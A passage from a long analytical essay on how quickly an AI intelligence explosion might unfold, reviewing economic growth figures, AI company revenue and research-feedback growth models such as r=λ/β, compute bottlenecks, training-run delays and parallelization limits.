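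His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Someone watching world output would have learned about 150 years too late that the balance of power had changed.

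The example strongly supports Kokotajlo's point about output. But the conquests took two centuries and the conquered people could see them happening, so the example is not a precedent for a final year without visible signs. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates.

He proposed judging the speed of takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. Do smaller failures come first, so that people can learn from them? Are the important AI systems varied, or copies of one model? Are many people worried, are several projects near the front, and is the world already visibly strange? These are harder to score than growth, but they describe what people would be able to do about the problem. (Davidson's measure of capabilities, published by Open Philanthropy, also does without output.)

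### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who disagree with Yudkowsky about almost everything else, share his view that adoption is slow. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, which usually takes decades. When factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained only a little until they had redesigned their factories around electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy eventually, much as electricity did.

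If they are right about the whole economy, output would never double in a year, and there would be no final year before a singularity to look for. AI would matter slightly more each year for many years.

However, their best evidence comes from places such as factories and hospitals, where new technology has to fit around existing equipment, habits and rules. An AI company can start using its own model on the day it finishes training, and it doesn't need a regulator's permission to have the model write code. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while adoption stays slow nearly everywhere else. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would give AI systems much power over the world, but that is a separate argument, and the history of electric motors is not evidence for it.

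### The figures for late 2026

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's October figures as 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. So growth has slowed slightly during a year of very fast AI progress, mainly because of an energy shock.

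Both organisations think the AI boom has kept growth from falling further. But much of that effect comes from spending on chips and other equipment, which raises output whether or not the AI turns out to be useful.

Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, and Narayanan and Kapoor would all expect growth of about 3% at this stage. That rate is also consistent with Christiano's view if the first one-year doubling of output is still some way off. In the tripling example, AI adds less than one percentage point to growth five years before the doubling.

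If the OECD's growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to double over the four years from 2026 to 2029. Anyone who expects explosive growth by 2030 therefore has to expect either a fast takeoff by Christiano's test or extraordinary growth in 2028. This applies to the AI Futures Project's expectation of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if explosive growth would follow soon after.

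The evidence on adoption favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Xinhua reports from the OECD's outlook that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day. Most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it, like the early owners of electric motors. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it is used more widely and intensively. That would be a very good result for an ordinary technology, but it is well below the 2.5 points in the first year of the example.

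AI revenue fits Christiano's prediction better, that AI would be worth a lot before it was incredibly powerful. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). By 31 October it had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

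If a believer in fast takeoff thought that annual AI revenue before the explosion would peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely, then revenue near $100 billion rules out about four of the six steps. That would triple the odds in favour of slow takeoff. The actual shift should be smaller, because few people would have bet on the lowest steps. Machine translation alone was always going to be worth more than $10 million. Yudkowsky had also allowed for companies making a lot of money shortly before the end, and thought it would change nothing.

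The rate of growth matters as much as the level. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing as fast after catching up with OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's rate.

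Anthropic's revenue growth seems to be slowing so far. Its annualised revenue grew by about 70% from late May to the end of October, a pace that would multiply it by three to four in a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had also returned to an operating loss. Anthropic expects growth to slow from its historical pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026).

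Three- to fourfold growth is close to the tripling in the example, but it starts from a much lower base. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so Anthropic's revenue is less than a thousandth of it. If that revenue were all of AI's output and tripled every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy would begin in about six and a half years, or in a little over two with tenfold growth. Including other companies' revenue brings these dates forward slightly. If AI's output is three times as large, the doubling would begin only one year sooner in the tripling case. A slowdown in revenue growth would delay it.

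Revenue also leaves out a company's use of its best model for its own research, which is the use of AI that matters most here. The benefit appears in sales only later, if the company releases something better.

Investment is a more forward-looking sign. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. The total is about 11 times its annualised revenue, so the company is counting on either several more years of rapid growth or a great deal of outside funding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) cites media reports from before the company's stock market listing that put its likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and also describes growing nervousness among investors. In his reply about slow takeoff, Christiano had put the value of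 the whole technology in the low hundreds of billions of dollars.

This is evidence that investors have moved towards Christiano's view, or at least towards expecting very large profits. It is weaker evidence that he is right, because investors also put large sums into railways and the early internet and lost much of the money. Still, he had said that if AI revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions before AI transformed the economy, the outcome of his test would depend heavily on how one valued such speculative investments.

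The price of renting chips might give an earlier signal than any of these. Todd estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. If AI could fully replace a remote worker who earns $50 an hour, companies would bid the rent up a long way. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. Todd thought this could be a blip caused by popular coding tools. A large and lasting rise would be harder to dismiss, and it could happen even if regulation kept AI out of most of the economy, because AI companies would also be bidding.

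## Growth models of AI improving AI

Growth and revenue figures may show an intelligence explosion late or not at all, so some researchers directly model the feedback loop of AI improving AI. They borrow equations from the economics of research, which covers how much effort each new idea takes. The equations are simple enough to work through by hand and give a rate of progress for each month of the final year, but they rely on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

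### The standard equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use the usual form of the equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every month. If β is 1, the team adds the same fixed amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage as the software gets better.

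While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation it depends on A. If A measures how little compute an AI system needs to run, then doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

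growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, software improves at a steady percentage rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. Chan and colleagues express this as r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, with progress accelerating when r is above 1.

The step from A to E is less certain when software becomes more capable rather than more efficient to run. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but concede that this is questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not match a brilliant one, in which case gains in capability would contribute more than the equation implies.

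### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each time the software doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency. The first nine doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, or about 17 months in total. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

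The inputs are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for r extends below 1. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that the pace less than doubles. How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone doesn't determine it. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months.

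On the other hand, Chan and colleagues may set the starting speed too low, because they start the fully automated loop at today's pace even though full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 summary of Tom Davidson's work quotes an example that counts the extra labour. If 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the quality of software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by the time AI can do the research, ideas are so much harder to find that a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years. A company that has just trained such an AI could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the compute it used for training. Dividing the four million researcher-years among those copies gives about two weeks for the first doubling, though the figure in the example is about a month.

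If the first doubling took one month and everything else stayed the same, progress would reach the tenfold pace less than four months after full automation. In that case, people would still be doing part of the research for most of the final year.

### The last year in the same equation

Chan and colleagues don't work out what the final twelve months would look like, so the description below is derived from their equation.

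Each doubling is 24% shorter than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 months divided by 0.24, or about 19 months. At any moment before the end of that period, the growth rate is 1/((λ−β) × time left), and the next doubling takes 24% of the time left.

| Time left before the limit | Length of the next doubling | Pace compared with the start | Software compared with a year before the limit |
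|---|---|---|---|
| 19 months (full automation) | 4.5 months | 1 | 0.3 |
| 12 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.4 months | 3 | 6 |
| 3 months | 3 weeks | 6 | 35 |
| 1 month | 1 week | 19 | 600 |
| 1 week | 40 hours | 80 | 25,000 |

When the year begins, AI has been doing all the research for seven months, but the pace of progress is only about 1.6 times its initial value. Software becomes six times as good over the first six months, which is roughly what a whole year at the initial pace would bring, and nearly all the extraordinary progress comes in the second half of the year.

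A multiplier of 1.6 is hard to distinguish from an unusually good year. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace, about twice the historical rate, could be off by more than a factor of 1.6. Even if the estimate is right, the multiplier of 2 in the table doesn't mean that Anthropic has nine or ten months left, because the table starts at full automation, which hasn't happened, and compares later speeds with the speed at that moment.

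A weaker feedback loop would give more warning. If λ−β were 0.07 instead of 0.39, progress would take about eight years to reach the limit, and with one year left it would already be eight times as fast as at the start. With the stronger loop, progress would reach the limit sooner and would still be closer to its starting speed a year beforehand.

Outsiders would fall behind even if companies became no more secretive. Suppose a company always releases improvements three months after it starts using them. Its internal software is 1.8 times as good as what the public has a year before the singularity, and 35 times as good a month before.

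The same thing happens to anyone who has to approve a system before the company uses it, although the equation contains only software and labour, so it doesn't model decisions. If research continues during a month-long safety review that starts a year before the singularity, the company will have improved the system by a quarter by the time reviewers approve it. If the review starts two months before, the improvement will be sixfold.

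### Below 1, and near the limit

If λ is 1 and β is 1.25, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the fifth takes nine months and the ninth takes 18. Software keeps improving, but it does not reach a singularity at any finite date, so there is no final year before one.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. If full automation cut the first doubling to two weeks, as in the example with 100 million copies, ten doublings would take about a year, even though each took longer than the one before. At today's pace they would take nearly four years. Progress could therefore speed up greatly and then slow down, and people living through the start of this could easily mistake it for a singularity.

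When r is above 1, the formula must fail before it reaches its limit, because the limit would require infinite progress from infinite labour. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that chip speed is limited. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, so their results are poor evidence about software that doubles in a week.

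It therefore makes more sense to count the final year back from some very fast pace than from infinity. If the explosion arrives when progress reaches ten times its starting pace, the final year starts five months after full automation, when progress is only 1.4 times its starting pace.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to treating the loop as continuous. An AI system does research, the company uses the results to build a better system, and only then can the better system start work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, then only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by then, no matter how fast the gain per round increases.

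To reach infinity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Halving every round would be enough. But if rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit and infinity never comes. Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. (He uses the letter r for 1+λ−β, not for λ/β. With the numbers above, both happen to come to 1.39, which makes them easy to confuse.)

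His argument rules out progress reaching infinity, but not a year of very fast progress. If new software in the earlier equation starts helping with research only once every three months, about as long as a large training run, this minimum generation time delays the explosion but doesn't stop it.

Software then takes about 27 months to make the progress it makes in 17 months in the continuous version, and about three years to reach the tenfold pace. Progress would also come in jumps, with long stretches in which an observer would see little change.

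Ord expects an explosion to begin with exponential progress at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at the start, and it finally levels off as the software approaches some ceiling. On this account, the final year would fall in the phase when the generation time is dropping. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-speed progress every year and many of the same dangers.

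He also warns against reading too much into a steepening curve. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is accelerating, but a quantity that keeps growing this way is still finite at every date. Conversely, some measures can become infinite without much happening. An infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI system never fails at the kinds of task in the test.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

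Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, covers the years before full automation, the point at which the standard calculation starts. Davidson's best guess was that training AI that could readily take over all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could take over a fifth of them. He thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

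He then estimated how fast companies would cross that gap. With human research and investment alone, he expected effective compute to roughly triple every year, which would close the gap in eight years. A more careful treatment of bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years, and letting AI do a growing share of the research brought it down to five. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

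In a separate account of the results, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that the transition would take less than a year even if progress had no sudden jumps, and about a 40% chance that it would take more than five. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year. If so, the final year before superintelligence would begin around the time of full automation or somewhat earlier, when people still do some of the work.

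The model is now mostly of historical interest. Its fastest scenarios depended largely on companies suddenly devoting a much bigger share of the world's chips to one training run, and Davidson guessed that this rush of investment would begin around 2034. The rush began about a decade earlier, which leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending later.

In his summary, Scott Alexander tried to remove the explosion by changing the model's inputs. He succeeded when he assumed that extra researchers working in parallel hardly help, or that tasks AI can't do hold up nearly everything. He thought both assumptions fit ordinary economies poorly. But the model's "conservative" settings also removed the explosion, even after he restored those two inputs, and he couldn't tell why. The model has dozens of inputs, so it is hard to know which assumption determines the result.

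### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

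The loop can stall if either efficiency or capability stops improving. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but progress is then limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to cover them with the same chips, so the total amount of AI labour stays the same. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1.

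For efficiency, Tadepalli compares two growth rates. The efficiency of AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, a ratio of 1.07 on a logarithmic scale. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, counting only the growth in horizons that comes from better software. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. At that rate, if people had to do half of the research at the start of a year, they would have to do about a sixth by the end. This gives returns of 3.45.

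Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two, which held in 80% of the simulations.

An explosion in Tadepalli's sense can also be very slow, because it only requires progress to keep accelerating. With returns of 1.07, a β of 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, progress would take about seven years to become ten times as fast. Some of the 49% would therefore not look explosive to people at the time.

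The model omits the compute that companies need for experiments, so even these results could overstate the speed. It also always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe full automation. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency at a task AI could already do, which probably understates its importance.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

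In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take for AI progress to accelerate with no growth in chips or staff. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, further improvements may become harder to find, which slows research, but AI also becomes more capable, which speeds research up. If the flow of new improvements rises by more than 1% on net, progress accelerates by itself. Under full automation, this condition is equivalent to λ > β.

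Their version has the advantage of applying before full automation, so they can compare it with current data. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. They also assume that r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a seven-point gain roughly triples research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

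The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is an average productivity gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. To average 15%, the engineers would have had to become nine or ten times as productive.

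But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the paper predicts that later points will be worth more than earlier ones. The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate in the paper puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI grew 100-fold in six months.

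In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues interpret the result similarly, and think productivity gains are still below the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it.

Progress might not stay above the threshold after crossing it. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that step's compute to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Inside a company, either could look much like the start of the final year.

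### What the models disagree about

The disagreement is partly about r. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, and Chan and colleagues use about 1.39. These values come from different methods and are close together, but they fall on or near the line between steady growth and acceleration. Using 1.39 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would lower the threshold from 15% per point to about 11%, still above the current 9%.

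Another part of the disagreement is about definitions. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. If Ord is right about generation times, that almost certainly can't happen. His argument is a much weaker objection to an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, because years of progress can happen in months without capabilities becoming infinite.

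The most important disagreement for the final year is about measurement. Cunningham and colleagues think that tracking their condition and forecasting when it might be met is arguably the most important empirical task in the field. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the loop might strengthen or weaken later. He is right that measurements can't settle whether progress would accelerate without limit, but a government or company mainly needs to know whether it will become several times faster within the next year or two, and current measurements do provide evidence about that. They would have to be precise, however. Starting from the same 4.5-month doubling and with β close to 1, progress reaches ten times its initial pace in 17 months if r is 1.39, but takes seven years if r is 1.07.

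## Evidence on what could slow the feedback loop

Progress could take 17 months or seven years to become ten times as fast, depending on r, so it matters how well anyone can measure r. The growth equation also leaves out other frictions by assuming that experiments need no chips, training a new model takes no time, and AI can do every research task.

### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they usually find the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains AI companies have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

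Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If efficiency quadruples, for example, r is 2. They made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, using the number of papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort and comparing its growth with the average growth in software efficiency.

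Chan and colleagues' central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data there also fit a loop that fizzles out. Forethought had also concluded, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

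Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision work that heavily inspired residual connections, a technique used in language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research outside the AI companies has grown more slowly than research inside them. If they are right, counting all research would show slower growth in effort for the same results, which would raise the estimate of r.

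A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same period, which probably makes r look too high. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when companies train with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when they don't. The estimates attribute the whole improvement to researchers, although part of it depended on having more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of changes like this may account for much of the measured progress. A software intelligence explosion would mostly lack the gains that depend on growing compute.

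Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that counts compute as an input alongside staff. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r just under 1.

The estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. Better data could narrow their range considerably. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

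### Experiments need chips

If a company went from a thousand human researchers to a million automated ones on the same chips, each would have a thousandth of the compute for experiments that a researcher had before. The extra researchers may still help if they can make up for this shortage, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the pace has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes a case, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. The same formula gives very different ceilings for nearby values of σ, if labour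 and compute matter equally at the start:

| Elasticity (σ) | Largest possible speed-up from more labour |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 (none) |

A ceiling of 32 times the old pace would hardly matter, because a company would then make more than two and a half years of software progress every month, but a ceiling of twice the old pace would prevent an intelligence explosion.

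Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They examined how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, its compute per employee should rise sharply.

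The first version counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute are good substitutes. The second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's best model. If research compute grows tenfold but the best model also takes ten times as much compute to train, the company can run no more full-size experiments than before. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

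The answers differ because the price of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages as models grew. Meanwhile, wages fell as a share of spending. If companies spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it to replace labour, but if it is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so the second version can't show how companies behave when that number changes. But taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the first result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

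Better algorithms don't remove the limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-size training runs in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments might remove it. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute for one full-size run. Companies can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it. But small tests can understate how much an idea helps at larger scales. A small test of the transformer, for example, would have shown only a small gain. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and checking which of their ideas still work at larger scales, but very few organisations have enough compute to do that check at frontier scale.

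They also work through the case where σ is exactly 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on compute, so if only labour grows, r is effectively cut to a third. All their central estimates then fall to between about 0.3 and 0.6, too low for the loop to sustain itself. Yet a thousandfold increase in labour would still multiply research effort by ten, the cube root of a thousand. If that made progress anything like ten times as fast, the speed-up would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, even though progress would later slow down.

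### Training runs take months

If each model has to help design the next one, training runs of three months or more limit a company to about four rounds of the loop a year.

Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast as the one before. Over the four quarters, the company makes one, two, four and eight quarters' worth of progress at the old pace, for a total of 15 quarters, or nearly four years of progress in one. If each model makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the total is about six quarters, which is faster than the old pace but not an explosion. The company reaches ten times the old pace by the last quarter only if each model makes research about 2.2 times as fast as the one before.

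Starting a new training run every month would produce models more often, but each model would still be developed by the researchers, human or automated, who were available when its run began. Each pass through the feedback loop would therefore still take at least three months.

A company could keep improving the same model after its main training or, as Chan and colleagues point out, use more efficient algorithms to reach the same capability with less training. Efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model better. If training becomes six times as efficient and the company cuts a three-month run to one month, only a twofold gain is left for improving the model. There is no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

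### The tasks AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous. The other ten days remain, so the project goes ten times as fast, and making the AI better at those tasks would not speed it up further.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) gives the general formula, Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. If AI does 90% of a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3. If AI does that 90% instantly, the project still takes 10 days. The slowest step increasingly limits the speed-up because it takes up more of the schedule as the other steps shrink.

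But by the same arithmetic, if AI learns to do half of the remaining work, the project takes five days and the speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold. Going from 90% to 95% automation therefore adds more speed than all the earlier automation. How much the remaining human work slows the feedback loop depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for the whole economy. In its model, better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, a singularity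 follows within six years. That period is too long to support many conclusions about a single year, and the simulation includes growth in hardware.

Tadepalli estimates that the share of research only people can do could fall from a half to about a sixth in a year. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up would then rise from twofold to about sixfold. At that rate, hard tasks would delay a tenfold speed-up by some months but not prevent it. However, he infers the rate from tests with clearly defined tasks, and nobody has good data on which parts of AI research will be hardest to automate.

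Narayanan expects the work between tasks to be the hardest to automate. In his view, AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify, leaving people the essential work that is hard to specify. His precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster and still need their engineers. He accepts that AI research may not follow the same pattern. Software engineering is still the closest precedent available, and it suggests that the human share of AI research may shrink more slowly than test results imply.

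*Does AI speed up research?* summarises a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that treats tasks as apples on a tree, with harder tasks higher up. An AI agent picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, and then the gains diminish sharply. Each new AI model could therefore bring a burst of progress that looks like the start of an explosion but ends when only tasks too hard for it remain.

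### A million researchers at once

The growth equation also assumes that a company can always use more researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that it can't. Doubling all of a robot factory's inputs at least doubles its output, but two research teams might produce the same paper. The factory's productivity also won't double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join it, because they have to find, make and test improvements, usually several times over.

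Some of the calculations in an AI experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. A million researchers also have to avoid duplicating plans and learn from one another's results. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology". If it improves as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it improves too slowly, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating.

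So on Trammell's account, an r above 1 isn't enough for an explosion. But he expects a large one-off gain when machines replace people, because copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share their logs without any training. That gain might come within a single year, and the ceiling might not matter until after that year. Copies also share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

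Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that more agents solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more repetition as companies add agents, and progress that is closer to linear than exponential.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, took 88 hours, and many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. Swarms can therefore do extremely hard work when they can check the answer, although one success doesn't show how much the last thousand agents contributed. Trammell proposes testing this more directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to make a small language model cheaper to train. The test would show how large a group can get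 before extra agents start repeating each other's work.

### Data that nobody can check quickly

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly worked around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. An AI working on AI research can also make a change, run a test and see whether the result improved, whereas one working on biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

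A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven across fields than to stop AI from improving AI research. A company could have an AI that was superhuman at AI research but whose knowledge of biology was improving at closer to the old pace.

Checking whether a training method works at full size can take a great many chips, while checking a proof takes little computing power. This limits an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), that AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for AI to master it just as suddenly. Patel is right that researchers can often check whether a change has worked, but the comparison holds best for small experiments.

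### Naam's case against a fast takeoff

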